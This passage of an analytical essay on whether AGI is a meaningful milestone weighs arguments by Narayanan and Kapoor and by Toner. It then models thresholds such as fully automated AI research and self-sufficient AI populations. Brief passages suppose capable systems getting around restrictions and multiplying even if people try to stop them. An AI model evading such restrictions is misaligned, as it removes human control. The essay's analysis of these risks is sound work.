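The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025, in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, that AGI isn't a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb. Everyone could tell when the Manhattan Project had succeeded because the bomb exploded, and it affected the war immediately. They expect AGI to have neither an obvious moment of success nor immediate effects. When OpenAI released o3 that year, some commentators called it AGI and others saw little improvement.

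They find a flaw in each common way of defining AGI. Definitions based on effects describe the world as much as the system, because whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are very hard to check. Definitions based on tests encourage developers to build systems that pass the tests, and those systems may be of little use elsewhere.

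Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the economic effects to take decades, because businesses have to develop products, train workers and reorganize before they benefit. This is a good reason for a company not to change its plans when someone announces AGI, but a weaker argument against a boundary in capability. A technology can cross a clear threshold long before it changes the economy, as electric motors did when they first ran, decades before they transformed factories.

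A further argument separates a system's capability from its power, which people control by deciding, for example, whether it can order materials or act on the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that there is no critical point at which people can no longer stay in control. But capability and power are not fully separate, because a capable system may be good at getting around restrictions.

Toner also wants people to stop treating AGI as a milestone, but would replace it with more specific ones. The term pointed in a useful direction when every system was far from every definition, but the best systems are now close enough that the differences between definitions matter. Toner suggests that people who only mean that AI will improve a great deal should say so, and that people who expect an abrupt change should say what event would cause it and why. Toner's examples include AI that fully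 automates AI research, AI as adaptable as humans, AI that no longer needs humans for energy or chips, and AI that deserves moral consideration. Each would still need a test, but people who disagreed would at least be talking about the same event.

### Thresholds in consequences

Some of Toner's milestones suggest that there could be a threshold in AI's effects, even if no task marks it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will improve itself without limit, but accept that it could, that this might make some effects discontinuous, and that people should set up early warning systems. They add that existing definitions of AGI don't capture this possibility. Hendrycks and colleagues also define AGI separately from "Recursive AI", which carries out all AI research and development by itself, and say that Recursive AI could arrive before or after AGI.

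Full automation could have sudden effects even if AI improves steadily. Suppose AI does its share of the research instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. If people still do 10 percent of the work, research can go at most 10 times faster. If they do 1 percent, it can go 100 times faster, and if they do none, they no longer limit it. Automating the last 1 percent can therefore matter more than automating the first 90 percent. But other limits may remain. If experiments that nobody can speed up take a tenth of the original time, research can go at most 10 times faster, even if AI does everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits of this kind from computing power, cost and the need for real-world data.

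A self-sufficient population of AI systems would have an even clearer threshold. Imagine 1,000 systems, each with the machines that power and repair it, all of which eventually wear out. If each system builds an average of 0.98 replacements, about 130 systems are left after 100 generations. If each builds 1.02, there are more than 7,000. The population shrinks below one replacement per system and grows above it, so nobody has to choose the dividing line. The capability needed to reach that rate depends on the systems' surroundings, including the price of energy and whether people try to stop them.

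A test for AGI could easily miss both thresholds, automated AI research and self-sufficiency. If Drexler is right, a collection of narrow services could automate AI research without any single system being general. The definitions of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Morris and colleagues don't require physical skills, so a system that meets them might be unable to repair the power station it depends on. Self-sufficiency doesn't require general capability either, since bacteria are self-sufficient without it.
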